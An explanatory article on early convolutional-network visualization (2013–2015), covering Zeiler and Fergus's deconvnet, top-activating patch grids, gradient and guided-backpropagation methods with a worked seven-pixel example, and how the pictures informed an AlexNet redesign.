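# Deconvolution and top-scoring image patches in early convolutional network visualization, 2013 to 2015

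## What did researchers want to know about the units of a convolutional network?

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network that passes an image through layers of small learned filters, applying each filter at every position. By 2013 such networks were the best image classifiers, but nobody could explain well what their middle layers computed. The people who train a network choose its architecture and labels but not its features, because training sets its millions of weights automatically. Between 2013 and 2015 several groups tried to find out what those features were by making pictures of them. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to project single responses inside a network back to pixels. Others collected the image patches that most strongly activated one part of a network and laid them out in a grid.

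Researchers were puzzled partly because the features worked so well on tasks they had not been trained for. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) adapted a network trained to classify whole photographs so that it could locate objects. Their system, R-CNN, reached a mean average precision of 53.7% on PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard detection benchmark, compared with 35.1% for an earlier method that used the same candidate regions. The inner layers therefore held information that was useful for more than the original task. Single filters may have come to represent nameable things, such as faces or wheels, or the information may have been spread across many filters, none of which meant much alone.

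### The two sets of labels

Researchers trained most of these networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the annual contest based on it. The first contest, in 2010, had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 object classes, compared with 19,737 images in 20 classes in that year's PASCAL VOC contest.

The other collection is Places, which Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition Using Places Database*. It holds over 7 million pictures, labelled by setting, such as bedroom, art gallery or bookstore, and not by the objects in them. If a network trained on ImageNet contains a unit that responds to dogs, that may well be because the training images were labelled with dogs, but a unit that responds to beds in a network trained on scenes would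 have arisen without anyone labelling a bed. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported such units in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which compared two networks with the same architecture. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images, and its top prediction was correct for 57.4% of test images. The other was trained on 2.4 million Places images in 205 scene categories, and its top prediction was correct for 50.0%.

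### One image through the network

That shared architecture is AlexNet, which revived interest in CNNs when it won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a journal reprint of their original paper).

An image enters the network as a grid of 227 × 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. (The AlexNet paper gives the side as 224, but Girshick and colleagues used 227, which gives a whole number of filter positions in the first layer.) A first-layer filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The network places the block over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is one number,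 the filter's response at that position. The network then shifts the block four pixels, a distance called the stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Since 55 positions fit along each side of the image, one filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of responses, called a channel or feature map. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels.

Two operations follow. The ReLU, max(x, 0), sets every negative response to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small region of a channel. If the largest response in a region is 5, pooling passes on the 5 and discards its position within the region. AlexNet uses regions of 3 × 3 positions with a stride of 2, which shrinks the 55 × 55 grid to 27 × 27.

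The second layer repeats the filtering on the first layer's pooled channels instead of the pixels. After the fifth convolutional layer and its pooling step (pool5), the image has become 256 channels of 6 × 6 numbers each. The fully connected layers that follow have no grid. The first has 4,096 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in pool5, so the layer needs nearly 38 million weights. The convolutional layers that produce pool5 contain only 6% of the network's parameters, according to Girshick and colleagues. The last layer gives one score per class, 1,000 for ImageNet or 205 for Places, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

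### Units, activations and receptive fields

A unit is one filter's response, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Its receptive field is the region of the image that can affect that number. In the first layer the region is just the 11 × 11 patch under the filter. Higher up it grows, since each unit combines several neighbours from the layer below, and each of those already covers a patch of its own. Zhou and colleagues, in the object-detector study, listed the sizes for their two networks:

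| Layer | Channels | Grid of each channel | Side of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 |

These are theoretical sizes, which follow from the architecture alone. The empirical receptive field, the part of the image that measurably changes a unit's activation, can be much smaller. For pool5, the same group measured it as a square roughly 70 pixels on a side.

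The papers use the word "unit" in two ways. Pool5 contains 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and each can be called a unit. Girshick and colleagues use the word this way when they remark that a unit near the centre of the grid covers almost the whole image, while the border cuts off part of the area covered by a unit near the edge. A few lines later they refer to 256 "functionally unique" units, using the word for whole channels, and Zhou and colleagues also count 256. Both counts are correct. The 36 positions in a channel share one set of weights, so, edge effects aside, they detect the same thing in different parts of the image. A statement about "half the units in pool5" is therefore best read as referring to 128 filters rather than 4,608 separate detectors.

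### Why the first layer is easy and the rest is not

Researchers can display first-layer filters directly, because a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights has the same format as a small colour image. The image typically shows an oriented edge or a pair of opposed colours. It also shows the pattern to which the filter responds most strongly. Before the ReLU, a first-layer response is a weighted sum of pixels, so among all patches of a given overall strength, the one proportional to the filter produces the highest response.

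Neither point holds in the second layer. A second-layer filter has a separate grid of weights for each of its dozens of input channels, and none of those channels is a colour. A large weight means that the filter's response rises when a particular first-layer filter responds at a particular position, which is hard to interpret visually. As an early workaround, Honglak Lee and colleagues (2008) drew a second-layer unit as a weighted blend of the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and noted that it is unclear how many filters to keep, that the discarded ones may matter, and that the blend ignores the nonlinear step between the layers. The last problem becomes severe in a network with five convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU and some by pooling.

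### Looking for the best stimulus

Neurophysiologists had met the same difficulty decades earlier. They could record from a single cell deep in the visual system but could not tell from its wiring what it responded to, so they showed the animal various things and noted which made the cell fire. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, reviewed a systematic version of this method that his laboratory had developed on anaesthetised monkeys. The experimenters first presented many three-dimensional models of animals and plants to find objects that excited the cell. They then showed images of those objects on a monitor, picked the most effective one and simplified it step by step while they watched the cell's activity. The simplest combination of features that still evoked the maximal response was the cell's critical feature. One cell responded best to a water bottle, and its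 critical feature was a vertical ellipse with a projection pointing down from it. Another responded best to a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded knob on a rounded body with a smooth, concave neck between them, and the cell's response fell by 85% when the neck was straight. From hundreds of such cases Tanaka concluded that most cells in this region require moderately complex features, more complex than an edge but much simpler than a bottle. His search for the best stimulus is close to what the makers of patch grids later did with networks, but the simplification that followed kept him from concluding that the first cell detected bottles. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier paper of his as a precedent for simplifying images.

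With an artificial network one need not rely on a stock of objects at all, since one can compute the stimulus. Erhan and colleagues called this activation maximization, and a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), traces the idea to them. They fixed the trained weights θ and looked for the input x that gives the chosen unit its highest activation h:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

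The constraint holds the overall strength of the input at a set value ρ. Without it, turning up the contrast could raise the activation indefinitely. The search starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, rescales the image and repeats until the activation stops climbing. The networks were small and trained without labels, on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 × 12. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised the experimenters because such a search is not guaranteed to have a single maximum. Some third-layer units gave shapes like half-formed digits, and others gave corners. On modestly larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single answer. Erhan and colleagues had also considered simply picking the existing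 images with the highest activation. They objected that one must decide how many images to keep and how to work out what they have in common, and that inspection may not reveal which part of each image caused the activation. The same objections apply to the patch grids that came later.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used both methods on a far larger scale. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network on them, without labels, for three days on 1,000 machines. (The network's filters were local, but it was not convolutional, because each position had its own weights.) To find a unit that could tell cat faces from other pictures, they treated every unit as a classifier, tried 20 thresholds on its activation and kept the unit with the best accuracy. It scored 74.8%, or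 74.6% in one of their tables. The test images that activated it most, along with a synthesised optimal stimulus, supported the name "cat neuron". But answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, ten percentage points less. And since more than a third of the test images were cat faces, even a unit with no preference for cats would have had some among its top images. A face unit from the same network did better, at 81.7%. When the group removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the selectivity came from the data. Le and colleagues warned that a set of top stimuli can reflect noise and that a numerical search can get stuck at a local optimum.

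### The studies in order

Erhan and colleagues had guessed that convolutional networks might allow good visualizations even of large images. The work that took up the question for trained image classifiers came within about nineteen months:

- November 2013: Zeiler and Fergus publish the deconvnet.
- November 2013: Girshick and colleagues display the image regions that most excite single units of pool5.
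- December 2013: Simonyan and colleagues synthesise images that maximise a class score.
- December 2013: Szegedy and colleagues argue that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in single units.
- July 2014: Agrawal and colleagues publish further evidence of a distributed code for objects.
- December 2014: Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues present Places and compare the layers of object-trained and scene-trained networks.
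- December 2014: Springenberg and colleagues publish guided backpropagation, a variant of the deconvnet.
- December 2014: Zhou, Khosla and colleagues report object detectors in a network trained only on scene labels.
- June 2015: *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduces a live viewer of activations and a tool that synthesises more recognisable images.

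## How does a deconvolutional network turn one activation into a picture?

A photograph that strongly activates a unit does not show which part of the photograph was responsible, as Erhan and colleagues complained in 2009. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) addresses this problem with a deconvnet, which takes one activation value inside a trained CNN and sends it back down through the layers to the pixels. If the method works, the output is a picture of the pattern in the photograph that produced that value.

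### The procedure

The deconvnet's only weights are the filters of the CNN under study, so it needs no training of its own. It runs the CNN's operations roughly in reverse.

1. Run an image through the CNN as usual. In every pooling region of every channel, record which position held the largest response. These recorded positions are the switches.
2. Pick one activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero, in all channels and at all positions.
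3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the pooling region with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which turns signals in this layer's channels into signals in the channels of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in each lower layer until the signal consists of red, green and blue pixels.

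In the network that Zeiler and Fergus used, the fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 responses before pooling, or 43,264 numbers. The deconvnet keeps one of them. The transposed 3 × 3 filter spreads this number over a 3 × 3 patch in each of the 384 channels of layer 4. The next two layers widen the patch to 5 × 5 and then 7 × 7, and it keeps growing in the layers below. The finished picture is blank outside the unit's theoretical receptive field. Only layers 1, 2 and 5 pool, so the deconvnet skips the unpooling step in layers 3 and 4.

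The switches restore the position of each maximum but not the smaller responses in its pooling region, which is why Zeiler and Fergus call unpooling an approximate inverse.

They rectify because the CNN's ReLU leaves no negative values in its feature maps, and a valid reconstruction of a feature map should not contain any either. On the way down, they apply max(x, 0) to the signal from above. This rule does not use the response that the CNN computed at that spot on the way up.

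The transposed filter uses the same connections as the original, in the other direction. The original filter turns a small patch of values into one response. To go back down, the deconvnet multiplies each signal by the filter's weights and adds the resulting scaled copy of the filter to the matching patch in the layer below. Overlapping copies add up. In code, this means flipping the filter vertically and horizontally. If the CNN had no ReLUs or pooling, the picture of a second-layer unit would be the weighted blend of first-layer filters that Honglak Lee and colleagues drew in 2008, with no filter left out.

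Transposing a filter does not invert it. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels outputs zeros for both a uniformly grey image and a uniformly white one, so the original image cannot be recovered from the output. Zeiler and Fergus described the transposed filters as a way to "invert" the filtering in their 2013 text, but changed the wording to "approximately invert" in the version published at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2014.

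### An example with seven pixels

The whole calculation fits in a few lines if the image is a single row of seven pixels and the CNN has one filter, one pooling step and one unit on top. Let the image be

[1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 4]

and let the filter compute x(i) − x(i+1), each pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. It responds where brightness drops from left to right. The forward pass goes as follows:

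- Filter: [−2, 3, −2, 1, −1, −2]
- ReLU: [0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0]
- Max pooling in pairs: [3, 1, 0], with switches 2, 4 and 5
- Top unit, with weights [1, −1, 1]: 3 − 1 + 0 = 2

The last pair is a tie between two zeros, and the switch goes to the first of them, position 5. The deconvnet now starts from the activation of 2 and works down:

- Transposed top weights: [2, −2, 2]
- Unpool: [0, 2, 0, −2, 2, 0]
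- Rectify: [0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0]
- Transposed filter: [0, 2, −2, 0, 2, −2, 0]

In the last step, a signal of 2 at position i adds 2 to pixel i and subtracts 2 from pixel i+1.

The picture shows two drops in brightness, one from pixel 2 to pixel 3 and one from pixel 5 to pixel 6. The first matches the image, where brightness falls from 3 to 0, and it gave the top unit all of its positive input. The second is false, because brightness in the image rises from 1 to 2 between those pixels. The filter's response there was −1, which the ReLU set to 0, so it contributed nothing to the activation. The deconvnet still draws a drop there because the top unit has a positive weight on the third pooled value, and the switch for that value records a position even when the pooled responses tie at 0. If the switch had recorded position 6 instead of position 5, the false drop would have appeared from pixel 6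 to pixel 7.

The picture also leaves out inhibition. The filter responded with 1 to the drop from pixel 4 to pixel 5, and the top unit's negative weight on that response cut the activation from 3 to 2. On the way down, this inhibition appears as the −2 at position 4, which rectification sets to zero.

An image that is black except for its second pixel, [0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], also gives an activation of 2, and the deconvnet returns exactly the same picture, including the marks on pixels 5 and 6. The switch in the second pair moves from position 4 to position 3, but the signal there is negative and disappears in either case. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) says that unpooling seems to be the only step that uses information from the forward pass, apart from the value at which the deconvnet starts. That value only sets the strength of the picture,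 since doubling it doubles every pixel. In a CNN without pooling, the deconvnet would therefore produce the same pattern for a given unit on every image.

Zeiler's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, reports an experiment that shows how much of an image the pooling positions can preserve. He used a CNN with stochastic pooling, which picks one position in each region at random, favouring larger responses. A deconvnet then put the signals back at the chosen positions. For an image of a horse, the projection from the third layer kept much of the image's structure. When Zeiler instead picked positions with equal probability, almost all of that structure disappeared, especially if he did so in the lower layers. This example is a single image, and Zeiler projected the whole layer's activity rather than one unit's, but it suggests that a recognisable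 outline in such a picture depends heavily on the switches.

### The earlier deconvolutional networks

The name is older than this use of it. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, had introduced it in 2010 for a model that learns features from images without any labels. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling and switches. Where a CNN computes features from an image, these models search for a set of features from which their filters can rebuild the image. For each layer, the 2011 model minimises the cost

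C(y) = (λ/2) ‖ŷ − y‖² + Σ |z|

Here y is the image, ŷ is the reconstruction, and z stands for the values in the layer's feature maps. The first term penalises differences between the reconstruction and the image. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The reconstruction from layer l is

ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ … F_l z

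where each F applies a layer's filters and each U unpools with that layer's switches. Finding z for a new image takes a search. The model goes through ten rounds per layer, and in each round it reduces the reconstruction error, shrinks small values to zero and updates the switches. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus trained four layers of this kind on 3,060 images from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs.

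They were already making pictures from single activations by projecting each of the largest activations in the fourth layer down to pixels separately. For a photograph of a woman, one projection showed her left eye, mouth and left shoulder and little else, and another showed mostly her hair.

The step from one activation to a picture existed before 2013, but Zeiler and Fergus applied it to a new kind of network, a CNN that had learned its filters by classifying labelled photographs. A single forward pass through the CNN replaced the search for z. They also added a ReLU to the downward path. The 2011 model didn't need one because its features could be negative and its pooling picked the value with the largest magnitude.

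These changes removed a way to check the method's output. In the 2011 model, the downward path is linear once the switches are fixed, so the projections of all the activations in a layer add up to ŷ, which can be compared with the photograph. The filters were trained to make the two match. A classifier's training does not push its transposed filters to rebuild an image. The ReLUs on the way down also mean that the pictures of two units need not add up to the picture of both together, because a negative signal from one can cancel a positive signal from the other only if the two are combined before rectification. Zeiler and Fergus list as a general shortcoming that their method shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

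### Why the picture is not a sample from the model

Zeiler and Fergus note that their projections are not samples from the model. The earlier deconvolutional networks could produce samples because they were generative, meaning they described how to build an image from features. In his thesis, Zeiler drew features at random, each about as often as it had been active on the training images, and projected them down to pixels. This produced new images, based on no particular photograph, that reflected what the model had learned about images in general.

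A classifier assigns a probability to each class given an image, but it does not represent how probable the image itself is, so it cannot be sampled to make new images. Adding a deconvnet does not change this. The deconvnet draws nothing at random, so the same photograph and unit always give the same picture, and without a photograph there are no switches to direct the signal. A deconvnet picture of a dog's face therefore comes from a photograph that the experimenter fed in, whereas activation maximization can produce an image that no camera took.

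One picture is weak evidence about what a unit responds to in general, because it comes from one activation on one photograph, and a different photograph may activate the same unit with a different pattern. Zeiler and Fergus therefore projected each channel's nine strongest activations separately and displayed the resulting pictures side by side.

They also write that a single picture resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. The seven-pixel example shows that this weighting can be wrong. Pixels 5 and 6 receive as much weight as pixels 2 and 3, although the drop that the picture shows at pixels 5 and 6 contributed nothing to the activation.

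### How close the deconvnet is to a gradient

About a month after the deconvnet appeared, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that it is nearly equivalent to computing the gradient of an activation with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. The standard way to compute it is backpropagation, which also computes how to adjust the weights during training. Like the deconvnet, backpropagation starts at the top and passes a signal down layer by layer.

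Simonyan and colleagues compared the two methods one operation at a time. Here f stands for the activation, Xₙ for the values that enter operation n, and Rₙ for the deconvnet's reconstruction of those values.

For a convolution with filter K, the gradient with respect to Xₙ is the gradient with respect to Xₙ₊₁, convolved with the flipped filter. The deconvnet obtains Rₙ from Rₙ₊₁ by the same convolution.

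In max pooling, a small change to the largest value in a region changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect. Backpropagation therefore sends the whole signal to the position of the maximum. The switch recorded that same position, so the two methods agree for pooling too.

At the ReLU they differ:

- Gradient: ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ · 1(Xₙ > 0)
- Deconvnet: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1(Rₙ₊₁ > 0)

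The symbol 1(…) equals one where the condition holds and zero elsewhere. The gradient computation passes the signal back wherever the CNN's ReLU was active in the forward pass, even if the signal is negative. The deconvnet instead passes back only positive signals, even where the ReLU was inactive.

In the seven-pixel example, the signal after unpooling is [0, 2, 0, −2, 2, 0] under either method. On the way up, the filter's response was positive only at positions 2 and 4, so the gradient rule keeps [0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 0]. The transposed filter turns this into

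[0, 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0]

These numbers are twice the gradient because the calculation began from the activation of 2 instead of from 1. If pixel 4 goes up from 2 to 2.1, the inhibiting drop grows and the activation falls from 2 to 1.9, which agrees with the negative value at pixel 4. The deconvnet has a zero there. If pixel 6 goes up from 2 to 2.1, the activation does not change, which agrees with the gradient of zero, while the deconvnet has −2. Both methods give 2 at pixel 5, but for different reasons, and with other numbers they would not agree. The gradient is positive because a brighter pixel 5 makes the inhibiting drop smaller, while the deconvnet's 2 comes from the filter response that the ReLU had switched off.

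Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualization generalises the deconvnet, because backpropagation can start from a unit in any layer, not only a convolutional one. They applied it to the class scores in the last, fully connected layer. The deconvnet is now usually seen as a form of backpropagation, and a recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists it under backpropagation-based methods.

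Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find the pattern that caused an activation. The gradient does not quite show this, because it measures how small changes to the image would affect the activation. The large value at pixel 5 in the example does not mean that the unit detected something bright there, since pixel 5 is among the darker pixels in the row.

In the ECCV version, Zeiler and Fergus write that their procedure resembles backpropagating a single strong activation, except that it treats the ReLU differently and leaves out contrast normalisation. Contrast normalisation follows pooling in the first two layers of their network and rescales each response relative to the responses of other channels, so a pixel can affect a unit by strengthening another channel and changing the scale. The deconvnet omits these effects, which the full gradient includes. Simonyan and colleagues' comparison covers convolution,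 pooling and ReLUs, so their conclusion that the methods differ only at the ReLU holds for CNNs built from those operations. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus displayed, the methods also differ at the normalisation steps.

A footnote in the same version reports that Zeiler and Fergus had tried the gradient's rule at the ReLUs but kept their own because the gradient's rule made the pictures "significantly less clear". Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but a clearer picture can be less accurate. In the example, the deconvnet produces two neat falling edges, one of which does not exist. The gradient's picture is harder to read but correctly describes how the activation depends on the pixels.

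### Guided backpropagation

The third rule came from work on a CNN for which the deconvnet did not work well. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had replaced every max-pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2, which also shrinks the grid. Without pooling there are no switches, so the deconvnet can produce only one fixed pattern per filter. These patterns were informative in the first three layers but lacked sharp, recognisable structure in higher ones. They attributed this to invariance, because a filter in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, whereas a filter higher up responds to many variants that no single image can represent. A useful picture of a higher unit therefore has to depend on a particular photograph.

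Their solution was to apply both masks at every ReLU. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) writes the three rules in a common notation, and notes that other researchers later reinvented this one under the name DeSaliNet. With x for the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and s for the signal that arrives from above on the way down, each method passes on the following:

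- Gradient: s · 1(x > 0)
- Deconvnet: max(s, 0)
- Guided backpropagation: max(s, 0) · 1(x > 0)

The seven-pixel example contains every case in which the rules let something through:

| Position | x | s | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picture | | | [0, 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0] | [0, 2, −2, 0, 2, −2, 0] | [0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0] |

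If x and s are both negative, all three rules block the signal.

Guided backpropagation removes the false drop at pixels 5 and 6, because the ReLU there was inactive in the forward pass, and leaves only the drop that excited the unit. Like the deconvnet, it omits inhibition, in this case deliberately. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop the backward flow of negative gradients, which belong to units that lower the displayed activation. The picture therefore doesn't show that the activation would have been 3 without the drop at pixel 4. Springenberg and colleagues also state that neither method computes a true gradient, and they call the result an "imputed" version of one.

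Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguish the methods by where each gets its information. Backpropagation uses the lower layers, and hence the image, to decide which values mattered in computing the activation. The deconvnet uses the higher layers to decide which values had a beneficial effect on it. Guided backpropagation keeps only values that meet both conditions. Because it uses the lower layers, it can do without switches. The pattern of active and inactive ReLUs there differs from one photograph to the next, which ties the picture to the image even in a CNN that never pools.

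To compare the three methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which made switches available. Guided backpropagation gave much better images than the other two methods in the highest layers. It worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that the comparison may have been unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had not been trained with pooling. They repeated it on CaffeNet, a publicly available network trained with max pooling, and again found guided backpropagation cleaner than the deconvnet. Each comparison used reconstructions for only four images, judged by eye. A picture can look cleaner because the method has left out something that affected the unit, as happens with pixel 4 in the example.

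## What did Zeiler and Fergus see in their pictures, and what did they use them for?

Zeiler and Fergus presented their visualizations of the trained network in one large figure. Layer 1 needed no projection back to pixels. For layers 2 to 5, they picked channels at random and found each channel's nine strongest activations across the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They then used the deconvnet to project each activation back to pixels and placed the result beside the image patch that had produced the activation.

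Zeiler and Fergus showed nine activations because a single best stimulus, such as the one activation maximization computes, does not show a unit's invariances. These are the changes to the stimulus that leave the unit active. Other researchers had tried to describe them by fitting a quadratic function to the activation around its peak, but Zeiler and Fergus argued that the invariances in higher layers are too complex for that. Nine real examples can show invariances without a formula. If all nine pictures for a channel show dogs' faces at different angles, the channel tolerates those changes of angle.

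### The layers, from corners to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus described the layers as follows:

- Layer 2 responds to corners and to other combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 captures similar textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text.
- Layer 4 is more specific to particular classes. One channel shows dogs' faces and another shows birds' legs.
- Layer 5 shows whole objects in widely varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

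In his thesis, Zeiler gives further examples, including grilles in layer 3 and children's faces in layer 4. According to the caption to the main figure, the nine pictures for one channel strongly resemble each other, vary more in the higher layers, and exaggerate the parts that help tell classes apart, such as the eyes and noses of dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus interpreted the pictures by eye. They point to individual channels by row and column, but do not count how many of the displayed channels fit a description, and they did not ask anyone else to label them. Showing only the top nine images out of 50,000 also leaves out everything that activates the channel less strongly.

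The general trend from layer to layer has better support, because two other experiments are consistent with it. In the first, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the network's features changed. Small changes to an image changed the first layer's features greatly, but had a much smaller effect on layer 7, the last layer before the class scores. The network's answer stayed stable when they shifted or enlarged an image, but generally not when they rotated it, unless the object had rotational symmetry.

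In the second experiment they trained a linear classifier on the features of one layer at a time, using 30 photographs from each category of Caltech-101. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 66.2%, 72.3%, 76.6% and 86.2% with layer 5. So the higher layers hold more information about object classes in a form that a linear classifier can use. But both experiments measure whole layers, so the results would be the same if the information about dogs were spread over a hundred channels and no single channel responded only to dogs.

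### The grass channel

The projections can show what a channel responds to when the patches alone don't make it clear. The nine patches for one layer-5 channel appear to have little in common, but their projections show the grass in the background and not the objects in front of it. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the channel responds to the grass. Someone with only the patches would probably have compared the foreground objects and found no pattern.

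Zeiler and Fergus considered their display better than a grid of cropped photographs. They write that the patches vary more than the projections because a projection contains only the structure within the patch that activates the channel.

The example is persuasive, but the projections are the only evidence that the channel responds to grass. Zeiler and Fergus did not cover the grass in those nine photographs, or show how the channel responds to photographs of grass with nothing in front of it. Either test would have been easy. If the projections are unreliable, the channel remains unexplained, because the nine patches have little in common.

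The grass channel also doesn't fit the description of layer 5 as a layer of whole objects. Zeiler says in his thesis that the projections from layers 4 and 5 reconstruct little of the background because it is irrelevant to predicting the class. That may be true of most channels, but grass helps a classifier tell a cow from a sofa, and nothing in the training penalizes the network for using it.

### Watching features change during training

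Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to follow channels through training. They saved the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs (passes through the 1.3 million training images). At each stage they took a channel's strongest activation over the training set and projected it to pixels.

The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train the network until it fully converged. They stopped after 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on a single graphics processor.

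Some rows of this figure change abruptly from one stage to the next because a different photograph now activates the channel most strongly. If two photographs give activations of 10.1 and 10.0, a slight adjustment of the weights can reverse their order, and the picture changes completely although the channel has hardly changed. The timing of 40 to 50 epochs is therefore a rough estimate.

Zeiler and Fergus also looked directly at the first-layer filters during training. They noticed that a few had grown much stronger than the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. They call this step crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

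### The redesign of the first two layers

The best-known use of the pictures was to improve AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy, visualized its first two layers and found two faults.

The first-layer filters were a mix of very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between. This fault was visible in the filters themselves, without a deconvnet. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

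Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to follow a pattern. For example, suppose stripes repeat every 5 pixels and a filter's response rises and falls with them. With a stride of 4, the network samples this response at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which fall at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 within the stripe. The samples repeat only after 20 pixels, so the second layer receives the same input as it would from stripes four times as wide. A stride of 2 gives two and a half samples per stripe, which is enough to represent the true width.

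Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the second layer's projections no longer showed aliasing.

The redesign also reduced the network's error rates on the validation set. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first answer is wrong, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. Top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, a difference of about 800 of the 50,000 images.

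The two changes that the pictures suggested may not account for all of this gain, because the redesigned network also differed from AlexNet in other ways. Its second layer had a stride of 2 instead of 1, and layers 3 to 5 had dense connections, in which every filter receives all the channels of the layer below. AlexNet lacked some of these connections so that it could run on two processors.

Zeiler and Fergus probably chose the second layer's stride to limit computing time. Halving the first layer's stride quadruples its number of filter positions, from 55 × 55 to 110 × 110, which gives the second layer more to process. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) used the same first layer in one of their networks because it had proved beneficial on ImageNet. They explain that they gave the second layer a stride of 2 to keep the computing time reasonable.

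Zeiler's thesis contains a useful comparison. It describes a network that keeps AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters and stride of 4 but has many more channels in layers 3 to 5. He had arrived at it by varying the sizes of the layers and measuring the error. Zeiler and Fergus also trained a network that combined these wider layers with the new first layer, so there are four cases:

| First-layer filters | Channels in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
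|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11, stride 4 (AlexNet copy) | 384, 384, 256 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11 × 11, stride 4 | 512, 1024, 512 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 512, 1024, 512 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Widening the middle layers lowered the error about as much as the redesign did, although nobody had seen anything wrong with those layers in the pictures. Of the two wide networks, both densely connected, the one with the new first layer had a top-1 error 0.8 percentage points lower and a top-5 error only 0.4 points lower. Each row is a single trained network, and the training details differed somewhat, so these small differences are uncertain. Still, the full 1.6 points are not a good measure of what the pictures contributed. The disappearance of the aliasing is better evidence that Zeiler and Fergus had diagnosed the fault correctly.

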